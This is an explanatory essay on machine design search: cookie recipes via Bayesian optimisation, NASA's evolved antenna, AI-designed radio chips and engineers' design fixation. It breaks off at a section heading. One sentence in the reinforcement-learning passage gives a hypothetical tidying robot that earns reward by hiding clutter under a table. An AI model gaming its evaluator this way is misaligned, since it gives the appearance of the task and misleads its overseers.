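# Machine search versus human design: how learned systems find what engineers miss, and the risk of depending on them unexamined

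## What does it mean to find a design by search?

Design search is a family of computer methods that generate candidate designs, score them and use the scores to choose what to try next. The design may be an antenna, a radio chip, a computer program or a recipe. Engineers more often start from a type of device whose physics they already know and adjust a few of its dimensions until it fits the job. A search needs only a way to describe candidates and a way to score them, so it can find designs that no engineer would have considered as a starting point. Searches have produced radio chips whose layouts, Princeton University (2025) reports, "defy intuition but outperform traditional chips". *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that found algorithms by having language models rewrite computer code.

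### The parts of a search

Every search has a design space, an objective, an evaluator and a rule for choosing the next candidate. All four are easy to see in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (2017), in which Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues reported 144 experiments. Software proposed recipes for chocolate chip cookies, people baked them in Google's kitchens, and employees there rated the results.

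The design space is the set of all designs, good and bad, that a given description allows. For the first cookies, the description fixed the flour, butter and egg and let other things vary: 150 to 500 grams of sugar, up to half a teaspoon of salt, and chips of dark, milk or white chocolate. A search can't find a design outside this space. Trials on the original list could never have included cayenne pepper, which the experimenters added themselves on the fifth day of baking. In California, the recipe with the highest predicted score had 90 grams of sugar, the lowest amount allowed there, so a cookie with even less sugar might have done better.

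The objective is the number to raise or lower, such as signal loss or chip area. Here it was the average taste score. That average doesn't show that some tasters liked the cayenne and others didn't, and Kochanski and colleagues call relying on an overall average a limitation of their experiment.

The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate, such as a simulator, a test suite, a physical measurement or another model. For the cookies, it was people filling in a rating form, and their ratings were noisy. In Pittsburgh, each taster compared the new cookies with a control cookie eaten at the same sitting. In California, diners took a cookie with lunch and could rate it on a tablet near the exit, and the experimenters got about 7 responses for every 100 cookies served.

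To choose recipes, Google's Vizier software fitted a statistical model of taste as a function of the ingredients, then proposed the recipe with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best so far, counting anything worse as zero. Expected improvement is high for recipes with a high predicted score, and also for those whose score is very uncertain, because they have some chance of being excellent. Many of the cookies baked were therefore mediocre. According to the fitted model, the average recipe baked in Pittsburgh was about as good as a random one, but the best recipe the model could find in each study was much better than random.

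Random recipes are a weak comparison, though. How impressive a searched design looks depends on the baseline, the human design or simpler method it is compared with. The Pittsburgh tasters' first control was a packaged Chips Ahoy cookie. The experimenters later baked their own control, partly because the test cookies were regularly beating Chips Ahoy and partly to make the comparison closer.

Inverse design is the process of starting from the behaviour engineers want and computing a structure that produces it. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) defines the problem formally as finding, for a target $y^*$, a design $x$ whose response $f(x)$ is as close to $y^*$ as possible. Many designs can have the same response, so a target rarely has a single answer, and two runs of the same search can return devices that look very different but work equally well.

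### Ways of choosing the next candidate

Exhaustive search scores every design in the space, so it cannot miss the best one. It takes no skill to choose which candidate to try next. For example, someone who has forgotten the code to a four-digit bicycle lock is certain to open it by trying all 10,000 combinations.

Evolutionary search repeatedly varies the best designs so far and keeps the variants that score well. Horse breeders do this when they mate their fastest animals and then mate the fastest of the foals. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the computer version, in which a program copies a data structure, changes some of its elements at random, scores the copies, and breeds from the winners. For example, to evolve a walking robot, a researcher might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls. The method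 needs only a score for each design, so it works on almost anything. It is also wasteful, since most random changes make a good design worse.

Gradient-based search uses more information. A person adjusting a shower turns the hot tap slightly, feels whether the water has improved, and keeps going in the direction that helped. With numbers in place of taps, the search computes how the score would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves all the parameters a little way in the improving direction. The obvious way to compute this takes one extra simulation per parameter, which is hopeless for an optical device with a hundred thousand adjustable pixels. Molesky, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Outlook for inverse design in nanophotonics*, explain how the adjoint method gets round the problem. Let $F$ be the objective, $\epsilon$ the material at each point, $\psi$ the light field,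 and $M(\psi,\epsilon)=0$ the physics that ties the field to the material. Then

$$\frac{dF}{d\epsilon}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial \epsilon}-\frac{\partial F}{\partial \psi}\left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial \psi}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial \epsilon}$$

Multiplying out the last term from the right takes a field calculation for every pixel, while multiplying from the left takes only one in total, because the term's first two factors are the same whichever pixel changes. In *Adjoint method and inverse design for nonlinear nanophotonic devices*, Hughes and Minkov (2018) put the total at two full simulations, however many parameters there are. But a slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood, so the search climbs to a nearby peak, and as Molesky and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that this peak is the highest. Evolutionary search has no such guarantee either.

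Reinforcement learning searches over ways of behaving. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive rewards for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it, and over many attempts the training strengthens whatever behaviour collects the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule for which action to take in which situation. A designer can use the same method by treating a layout as a sequence of moves, one component placed at a time, with a score for the finished arrangement. Every kind of search is open to evaluator exploitation, which means scoring well by using a flaw or gap in the evaluator instead of doing the intended job. For example, a tidying robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter can score well by pushing things under the table.

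A surrogate model is a trained model that predicts a design's score much faster than a full simulation, much as an experienced baker can tell from a recipe that the cookies will be too salty. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes a typical loop: train neural networks on simulated detectors, optimise new designs against the networks, check selected candidates in the slow simulator, and repeat. The resulting designs were much better than those used for training, though the test covered only a small set of optical elements and a few simple layouts. *Data-efficient Bayesian-guided design selection from large candidate sets* (2026) points out that a surrogate first needs informative training data, which can take substantial resources to gather when the design space is large. Bayesian optimisation, the method behind the cookies, reduces the data needed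 by updating its surrogate after each round of results and using the surrogate's uncertainty to pick the next experiment.

When the design is a text, a language model can write the variations. Usually, the model receives some parent programs and their scores and writes a new program in a single reply. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) let the model run experiments on its candidate program between official evaluations, and compared this with an otherwise identical system without the experiments. The version with experiments produced better programs on two design tasks, with three different language models. It also needed far fewer official evaluations to match the final quality of its rivals, but the cost was comparable.

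A search counts as learned when a trained model proposes candidates, predicts their scores, or both. Plain evolutionary and gradient-based search use no trained model, but in practice people mix the methods freely.

### Why "exhaustive" is seldom literal

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that looks for the shortest sequence of machine instructions to compute a given function by trying all the sequences. With a hundred instructions to choose from, there would be a million sequences of length three, and each further instruction would multiply the count by a hundred. The search therefore typically used only a subset of the processor's instructions and a quick probabilistic test to throw out wrong candidates. It was exhaustive only within a space that a person had already cut down. Even there, it found what Massalin called "startling programs", which bore little resemblance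 to the ones people had written.

The time needed to test every possible design grows quickly with the number of features. A design with forty yes-or-no features, such as forty spots on a board that either carry metal or don't, has $2^{40}$ possible versions, about 1.1 trillion. Simulating them all at one second each would take about 35,000 years. A surrogate that takes a microsecond per prediction could cover them in about 13 days, which is feasible, but it would give predicted scores rather than true ones. Ten more features would turn the 13 days into 36 years, and bringing that back down to 13 days would take about a thousand machines working in parallel.

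Real design spaces are far larger than that. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, published in 2024, divide a flat antenna into a grid of 12 by 12 pixels. If each pixel is either metal or bare, that makes about $2\times10^{43}$ layouts. Their evolutionary search keeps a population of about 4,000 and runs for 100 generations, with a neural network predicting the electrical behaviour of each layout. It finishes in about two minutes, after some 400,000 predictions, having scored fewer than one layout in $10^{37}$. (The network handles 4,000 layouts in just under a second. At that pace the forty-feature sweep could take nearly nine years, so the microsecond above is generous.)

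Before the search, Karahan and colleagues ran 300,000 fast simulations and 128,000 accurate ones to train the surrogate network. Together, these outnumber the predictions made during the search. Training the network would not be worthwhile for a single antenna, but they justify it partly by pointing out that the same network can be used to design many antennas.

Learned search evaluates designs that a model predicts will score well, and usually a few whose predicted scores are uncertain. It leaves nearly all possible designs untested, so the people who run it can very seldom say that the best design they found is the best there is.

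### Three things "understand" can mean

Golovin, Karro and Sculley (2017), in their paper on Vizier, write that any sufficiently complex system acts as a black box once it becomes "easier to experiment with than to understand". The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton chip work: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Remarks like these don't distinguish between knowing that a design works, knowing why it works, and knowing when it will stop working.

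All three can be known for a very small design. *Superoptimizer* (Cox, 2008) gives a three-instruction program of the sort Massalin's method finds. It returns −1, 0 or 1 according to the sign of a signed 16-bit number. Anyone can establish *that* it works by running it on all 65,536 possible inputs. Working out *why* it works takes a few minutes with the processor manual. The first instruction sets a second register to −1 if the number is negative and to 0 otherwise. The second negates the number, which on this processor sets a one-bit carry flag unless the number was zero. The third doubles the second register and adds the carry. A negative number therefore gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0, and a positive number gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Knowing this makes it easy to see *when* the program will fail. It returns −1 for the unsigned number 40,000, because the same bits represent a negative number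 under the signed convention. On a processor whose negate instruction leaves the carry flag alone, its results can't be trusted at all.

The cookie results are much less reassuring. The Pittsburgh scores showed that a highly rated cookie could contain a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne, but not why. When the search moved to California, it settled on less cayenne, possibly none. Kochanski and colleagues suggest that the baking procedure, the local population or the social setting might account for the difference, but their data can't separate these. A baker in another city would have two well-tested recipes and no way to tell which to use.

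Engineers can learn when a design fails without learning why it works. A manufacturer can test an antenna in hot, cold and wet conditions and record where it stops performing, but the results cover only the conditions somebody thought to try. If engineers understand why the antenna works, they can also anticipate failures in conditions nobody tested.

Verification means showing that a design meets a stated requirement, whether or not anyone knows why it works. Inspection means having a competent person trace how a system reaches its result and where it would fail. Many designs found by search could be verified but never inspected. That hardly matters for a cookie, but it matters more in cases of unexamined dependence, where people rely on a system that no one inspects and that would be hard to do without. Designs found by search therefore raise the questions of what search gains over human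 design and what people lose if no one inspects the result.

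## Why do engineers miss designs that a search can find?

Engineers miss good designs mostly because they never consider them. They start from types of device they know, divide the job into parts they can work on separately, improve those parts one at a time, and stop after a modest number of trials. They also tend to repeat features of designs they have seen. Most of these habits have sensible reasons, but each leaves part of the design space unexplored.

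### Templates and modules

The possible arrangements of metal on a wireless chip's silicon outnumber the atoms in the universe, according to Princeton researcher Kaushik Sengupta, interviewed in *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* (Sullivan, 2025). Engineers can't consider them all, so they build from the bottom up, combining known components such as antennas, resonators and signal splitters and adjusting the design as they go. Sengupta's search instead treats the whole chip as one object.

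*The Architecture of Complexity*, by the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), is the classic account of why people work with separate parts. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, but only thin partitions separate the cubicles within a room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles in each room will be about equally warm, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building will be nearly the same temperature.

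Simon writes $r_{ij}$ for the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of temperature difference. The building is nearly decomposable because $r_{ij}$ is large only for cubicles in the same room, and is below some small number $\epsilon$ for cubicles in different rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and responds only to their average temperatures in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough.

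Dividing a device into modules saves an engineer a lot of work. A device with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other. If the engineer can arrange the parts in ten modules of ten, there are 450 pairs inside the modules and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 interactions to think about.

But insisting on modules rules out nearly all possible designs. Simon writes that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable". He also argues that they are common in nature, because complex things form much faster from smaller things that are already stable. If he is right, the designs that engineers search may be unusually rich in good ones. But Simon admits that people may see modules everywhere because complex systems without them "escape our observation and our understanding". *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that his 1962 account leaves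 out non-linear causes, which are a problem for near-decomposability. For example, a change to one part may help or harm depending on what the other parts are doing.

### One change at a time

Simon also describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one after another and needs only about 500. Likewise, improving a design one part at a time works when a better part raises the score whatever the other parts are like.

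In many problems, changes that work well together make a design worse when tried separately. Suppose a device has three optional features. With none of them it scores 5, with any one it scores 4, with any two it scores 3, and with all three it scores 9. An engineer who starts from the plain device and tries each feature in turn will see the score fall every time and stop at 5. Trying pairs lowers the score further. Only someone who tests all eight versions is sure to find the 9. Bicycle gears are a bit like this. Extra sprockets, a longer chain and a derailleur each add weight and do nothing useful alone, but together they let the rider change gear.

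A simple local search, which makes the best single change available and halts when no change helps, can also stop at 5. Its result depends on where it starts. If it starts with two features, the best change is to add the third, which gives 9. If it starts with one feature, the best change is to remove it, which gives 5. A search that starts at 9 or 5 stays there, so four of the eight possible starting points lead to each score. With five searches from random starting points, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one finds the 9.

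An evolutionary search gets this benefit from working on a diverse population of designs at once, but the population has to stay diverse. The versions with two features are one step from the best design but have the lowest scores, so a search that breeds only from its top scorers will discard them first.

A surrogate model can help if it has learned how the features interact. A model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount would fit the seven other versions perfectly, by starting at 5 and subtracting 1 per feature, but it would predict a score of 2 for the eighth version, which really scores 9. A model trained on similar devices, in which the three features did work together, might predict the jump. Bayesian optimisation might also test the eighth version simply because its predicted score was uncertain.

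Engineers can avoid the problem with three features by testing every combination. With ten features, testing every combination takes 1,024 tests, while changing one feature at a time takes 11.

### Few trials

Most engineers can't run a thousand tests, because each one may need a slow simulation or a prototype. A search can evaluate far more designs by using a trained surrogate model to estimate the results.

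*Learning an Optimization Algorithm through Human Design Iterations* (Sexton and Ren, 2018) describes an online game called ecoRacer, in which players choose a car's gear ratio and when to accelerate and brake. They try to finish a track within a time limit using as little energy as possible. In the first month, 124 people played more than 2,000 times in total, or about 16 times each on average. Only a few made more than 50 attempts, and even fewer beat a Bayesian optimisation algorithm. Quite a few players improved faster than the algorithm at first, but then gave up.

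In this game, some people got more out of their early trials than the algorithm did, and it beat most of them by carrying on. The players were volunteers who could leave at any time, so the result may reflect patience more than engineering skill. A company can pay engineers to continue, but it also has to pay for every trial. Sexton and Ren note that some people have done better than existing algorithms on other problems, including protein folding and robot path planning.

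### Fixation on familiar examples

Design fixation is the tendency to repeat features of designs one has already seen, even when those features are bad. David Jansson and Steven Smith first demonstrated it experimentally in engineering in *Design Fixation* (1991). They asked people to design a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Half the participants saw only the problem, and the other half also saw a picture of an existing solution. The main finding, according to *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006), was that participants who had seen the picture used features of that design more often. Experienced designers did this too. People repeated even faulty features and features they had been told to avoid.

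The groups were small. An anonymous outline of the paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), lists 31 students in one experiment (15 without the example and 16 with it) and 13 professional engineers in another.

In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues tested whether people who study design resist the effect. They analysed the work of 31 people at a 2008 workshop, mostly engineering academics who taught or researched design. The task was to invent a way of shelling peanuts quickly in places without electricity, with a prize for the most solutions. Nine people saw only the problem. Another 12 also saw a poor example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but didn't separate them from the nuts. The other 10 saw the press along with aids such as useful analogies and a list of energy sources.

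Those who saw only the press had significantly fewer ideas than those who saw no example. They also reused more of the press's features, and more of their designs ran on petrol engines. They only partly noticed the press's influence. The aids seemed to help, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.08 for the share of the press's features reused), and the people who received them still had fewer ideas on average than those who saw no example.

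Attempts to repeat the 1991 finding have had mixed results. In *Fixation Effects*, Purcell, Williams and Gero found clear fixation when they used the original example with designers from the original discipline, but none with designers from other disciplines or with a different example. Perttula and Liikkanen conclude from this and later work that people fixate on examples that use the typical principles of their own field. If so, engineers are most likely to fixate on the standard solutions they learned in training.

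Perttula and Liikkanen also offer a less worrying explanation for the drop in ideas. If an example contains a common idea that participants would have had anyway, showing it to them leaves them with fewer new ideas to add. In one of their earlier experiments, people who received examples at the start covered fewer kinds of solution than those who received them after twenty minutes. Their explanation could account for some of the lost variety, but it doesn't explain why anyone would copy a faulty feature.

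Examples can also be useful. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* and found that people who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas but more novel ideas. Hiding examples doesn't fully prevent fixation. In the University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas*, students who worked without an example produced more concepts, but these stayed closer to their own first ideas.

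Nearly all this evidence comes from short exercises. Researchers know little about fixation in long professional projects with experienced teams, as Cambridge Network's *Thinking inside the box* acknowledges. Fixation probably matters less in chip design than the need to design in modules. Even an engineer with no fixation couldn't work out in her head how a hundred or more interacting pixels of metal would behave.

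### The price of comprehensibility

Let $D$ be the whole design space, $A$ the subset of designs that people can analyse, and $f(x)$ the score of design $x$, where higher is better. Every design in $A$ is also in $D$, so

$$\max_{x\in A} f(x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in D} f(x)$$

The best design that people can analyse is never better than the best design in the whole space, and the difference between them is what we lose by requiring that people can analyse the design. If people could analyse only versions of the three-feature device with at most one feature, the best they could do would be 5, a loss of 4. Sometimes we lose nothing, as with the three-instruction program that returns the sign of a number. It takes only a few minutes to understand, and a superoptimizer wouldn't find a shorter one.

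This inequality compares only the best designs that exist, and usually neither an engineer nor a search is guaranteed to find them. A search can easily return something worse than a good conventional design, and the no-free-lunch theorems prove that no search method outperforms the others when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Engineers also fall short of the best design they could understand, because they run few trials and fixate on examples. Suppose an engineer's antenna scores 70, the best understandable antenna would score 80, and a search finds a strange one that scores 90. A search limited to understandable antennas could have gained 10 of those 20 points, so only the other 10 required a design engineers don't understand. Comparing the strange antenna only with the engineer's wouldn't reveal this split, so the fair baseline for a strange design is the best one found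 by a thorough search of understandable designs.

### What the price buys

In another of Simon's examples, two watchmakers named Hora and Tempus each make watches with 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put his unfinished watch down, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption costs him only the unit in his hands. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus will take about 4,000 times as long per watch. (The exact figure for his model is nearer 2,000. Simon's shortcut counts five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them run to the full ten.)

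Modules save time in testing for much the same reason. Ten modules with 100 settings each need 1,000 tests if they don't affect one another. Without modules, a device with the same settings has $10^{20}$ combinations. Real modules affect one another a little, so engineers still need to test the whole device, but by then they know that each part works.

Modules also make devices easier to repair and certify. A mechanic can replace a worn bicycle chain without touching the brakes. If every part of a device affects every other, a fault in one part can cause problems anywhere, and the only fix may be to replace the whole device. An inspector who has already approved a brake unit can accept it in a new vehicle after checking how it connects to the rest. If a device doesn't divide into modules, an inspector has to approve the whole device again after every change.

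These advantages are worth more for some products than for others. Nobody repairs a radio chip, and a team that already has a trained surrogate can run the search again when the requirements change. A power station has to last for decades, and its staff will need to replace parts while the rest stays in place. People also need some understanding of a design to notice when a search has gone wrong. Sengupta told Sullivan that the Princeton system can produce faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones, and that human designers still have to correct the faults.

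Ease of repair doesn't count towards a design's score unless someone includes it in the objective. A search that only minimizes signal loss will give up any amount of repairability for a tiny improvement in the signal.

### The Bitter Lesson

The usual argument for relying on search comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but progress later plateaus, and a breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

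Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, search also succeeded in Go, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

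The argument applies fairly naturally to engineering. Templates and modules encode what people know about where good designs are likely to be. That knowledge helps an engineer who can run only fifty trials choose which designs to try. But it also rules out most of the possible designs, so a search that can run fifty million trials may do better without it.

One good reply comes from the economist DeLong (2025), who accepts in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that scale has kept winning but asks where that stops, and what people should do about problems that don't suit search and learning. Many engineering problems may be of this kind. In chess and Go, a program can work out the result of a game from the rules with very little computation. An engineer has to build an evaluator to score designs, and a good one contains a lot of human knowledge. The antenna surrogate that Karahan and colleagues trained,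 for example, learned from simulations based on physics that people had worked out, so human knowledge went into scoring the designs instead of proposing them.

Cheaper computation also does little to speed up physical trials. In the search for a better cookie, people had to bake and eat every batch. When each trial uses up a prototype or takes a week in a laboratory, knowledge that reduces the number of trials is still useful.

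Some human knowledge remains even in Sutton's own examples. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. They use it because people understood that a cat in the left corner looks much like a cat in the right one. The practical question is therefore how much knowledge to build in, and what kind. Sexton and Ren built in knowledge of how to search by adjusting their algorithm to imitate an effective human player of ecoRacer, which improved its performance. Sutton might not object, since he wants machines "that can discover like we can".

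Sutton's argument also concerns only which methods perform best. It gives no reason to think that people can safely depend on devices they don't understand. If he is right about performance, engineers who insist on understanding their designs will have to turn down better and better alternatives.

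## How has search produced better antennas, radio chips and optical parts?

Engineers have built and measured antennas, radio chips and optical parts designed by search. NASA flew a satellite antenna designed by evolutionary search. Researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras made radio chips by combining evolutionary search with a neural network, and a team led from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light made optical parts using gradient-based search. The measurements leave little doubt that these designs work. How much of each improvement came from the search is less clear, because nobody knows how good the conventional designs could have become with the same amount of searching.

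### A bent wire for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission put three satellites into orbit to measure how solar activity affects Earth's magnetosphere. Each was about half a metre across, weighed about 25 kilograms, and needed one antenna on top and another underneath. The mission's managers hired a contractor, who produced a quadrifilar helix, a standard antenna with four wires wound in a spiral. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an alternative.

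The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm wide. It also had to reflect very little power back down the cable. Engineers measure reflection with the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which is 1 when nothing reflects. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving, which allow reflections of about 0.8% and 4% of the power. The antenna's gain had to be at least 0 decibels at every angle from 40° to 80° away from its axis, meaning its signal there had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions.

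Linden and colleagues represented each antenna as a small program for building it. One instruction adds a straight piece of wire of a given length, and three others turn the direction of the next piece. A mutation that changes an early turn rotates everything built after it without changing its shape. In the first version, the program built one arm, and the software added three copies at right angles to make a four-armed antenna.

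The evaluator was a simulation of each antenna's reflections and of its gain at 5° intervals. The search tried to minimise

$$F=\text{vswr}\times\text{gain}_{\text{error}}\times\text{gain}_{\text{outlier}}$$

The first term penalises reflections, the second penalises gain that misses its target, and the third grows with the number of directions in which the gain is below the minimum. The terms are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the score. The reflection term stops falling once the VSWR reaches 1.1, which is good enough, so reducing reflections further does not improve the score.

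*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) presented a flight prototype. While an evolved antenna was in flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The satellites now also needed a signal of at least −5 decibels, about a third of an ideal antenna's strength, within 40° of the antenna's axis. Further evolution of the four-armed design could not have met this requirement, because the design's symmetry cancels the signal along the axis.

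The team therefore switched to searching for antennas with a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been difficult to make precisely enough. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the team replaced the third term of the objective with a penalty for gain that varied around the axis.

They rewrote the gain term too. For each direction, let $g$ be the antenna's gain, $t$ the target and $o$ a lower limit. The penalty is then

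$$p(g)=\begin{cases}0 & g\ge t\\ t-g & o\le g<t\\ (t-o)+3(o-g) & g<o\end{cases}$$

At the angles that mattered most, the target was 2 decibels and the lower limit was 0. A gain of 1 therefore received a penalty of one point, and a gain of −1 received a penalty of five. The mission required only 0, so aiming for 2 left some room for error. Penalties at these angles were also weighted up to ten times as heavily as those near the axis.

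A prototype of the new antenna, a single wire with several bends, was ready within a month of the change. Tests in a radio-absorbing chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the requirements. NASA launched the satellites on 22 March 2006 with this design, ST5-33-142-7, as one of the mission's antennas. Linden and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

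On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas together had an efficiency of 38%, one contractor antenna and one evolved antenna had 80%, and two evolved antennas had 93%. Antenna efficiency usually means the share of the supplied power that leaves as radio waves. The evolved antenna also needed no phasing circuit, and it took about three person-months to design and build instead of five.

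However, the measured patterns that Linden and colleagues show with these figures belong to a different evolved antenna, ST5-104-33. NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* says that the team used two evolutionary algorithms, and Tech Briefs reports that they built two new antennas after the orbit changed, one of which was approved for flight. ST5-104-33 is probably the other one. The efficiency figures are therefore good evidence about evolved antennas for this mission, but perhaps not about the exact antenna that flew.

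The human baseline was one contractor's design. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the best antennas from both algorithms had beaten it before the orbit changed, so the advantage didn't depend on one lucky run. But a contractor with the same simulator and time to try thousands of helices might have narrowed the gap.

Linden and colleagues' account of a second antenna, for a NASA communications satellite, shows more clearly how much effort was involved. They ran about 150 evolutionary searches of up to 50,000 evaluations each. They then improved the best antenna from each search with up to 100,000 further evaluations, and repeated this step for the best 23. In all, they simulated up to 25 million antennas. Most of the final 23 came very close to the specification, but only one exceeded it. The team checked that one in more accurate software, tuned it slightly and built it, and the measurements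 largely agreed with the simulation.

Both antenna searches scored their candidates entirely in simulation. Scoring candidates on real hardware can produce stranger results, such as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit and another circuit that became a radio.

### Radio chips from a trained surrogate

The Princeton and IIT Madras work, published in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, concerns chips for millimetre waves, which have frequencies of roughly 30 to 300 gigahertz. At these frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip strongly affects how signals travel through it. Designers usually adjust a familiar arrangement of parts, often through parameter sweeps, which *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from the Princeton group, describes as time-consuming. The 2024 system instead treats the metal as a pattern of pixels.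 According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a newsletter article, it used a neural network and an evolutionary algorithm to design components including antennas, filters and power splitters.

The objective in this kind of search usually concerns scattering parameters. Engineers call each place where a signal enters or leaves a circuit a port. The scattering parameter $S_{ij}(\nu)$ gives the strength and phase of the wave that leaves port $i$ when a wave of frequency $\nu$ enters port $j$. If $S^*$ is the wanted behaviour and $\hat S(x)$ is the surrogate's prediction for layout $x$, a simple objective to minimise is

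$$L(x)=\sum_{\nu}\sum_{i,j}\left|\hat S_{ij}(x,\nu)-S^{*}_{ij}(\nu)\right|$$

For a filter, the wanted transmission would be close to 1 at the frequencies it should pass and close to 0 at the others.

*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) gives a clear example of the whole procedure, though for a circuit with much larger pixels than a chip's. A Doherty amplifier uses two transistors to stay efficient when the signal is well below full power, and a metal structure called a combiner joins their outputs. The search for a combiner goes as follows:

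1. Divide the area into a grid of 15 by 15 squares, each 1.8 mm wide and either metal or empty. This gives about $5\times10^{67}$ layouts. The squares are enlarged by 20% so that diagonal neighbours touch and current can flow between them.
2. Simulate about 75,000 layouts and expand these to 600,000 training examples.
3. Train a neural network to predict the scattering parameters from the layout.
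4. Let a genetic algorithm (a type of evolutionary search) breed layouts, with the network scoring each one in less than a millisecond.

Engineers then simulate the winner in full before building it.

*Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) used only 5,000 simulated layouts. Flipping and rotating them gave four times as many examples with almost no extra computation, because neither changes the circuit's physics. The network's predictions for the finished combiner agreed well with a full simulation at reduced power, and the researchers built a prototype. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (2026) reports measurements of two more prototypes and claims significant efficiency improvements at reduced power. So the general approach has worked on several circuits besides Princeton's.

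The Princeton group has also built amplifiers. One, cited in *K-TRAIL* (2026), keeps its maximum output power within a factor of two of its peak from 30 to 94 gigahertz. A second paper cited there covers amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz and adds reinforcement learning to the method. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by the group's leader, Kaushik Sengupta, says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Princeton University says the work won the top award at a major microwave conference in 2022, and a related paper won a journal's best paper award for 2023.

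In Wireless Design Online (2025), Sengupta calls the structures "complex" and "random shaped". He says people "cannot really understand them" and warns that human designers have to correct some faulty layouts. Both points fit this kind of search, in which the network predicts what a layout will do but provides no explanation. When a prediction is wrong, the designers have no reasoning to check and must rely on simulation or measurement.

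The best silicon circuits are a high standard, but comparing an amplifier with them doesn't show how much the search contributed. An amplifier's performance depends on its transistors and the rest of its circuit as well as on the metal pattern found by search. A cleaner test would replace only that pattern with the best conventional layout that engineers could find in the same time.

Wireless Design Online reports that work that used to take weeks now takes hours, but someone has to train the surrogate first. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* used about 75,000 simulated layouts for this. The time saved is therefore greatest for a team that can reuse the surrogate to design many similar parts.

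Another group of researchers searches without a surrogate, so it needs no training data. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes the method, which uses guided randomness to arrange several layers of metal, whereas the earlier Princeton work used one. The university, describing its own research, says the extra layers are a large part of why its chips perform better and are much smaller. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) agrees that existing generative methods handle only a single layer, but notes that searches without a surrogate are limited by the need for repeated full simulations. It proposes a trained model that can handle several layers and partly filled pixels.

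### Optical parts from gradients

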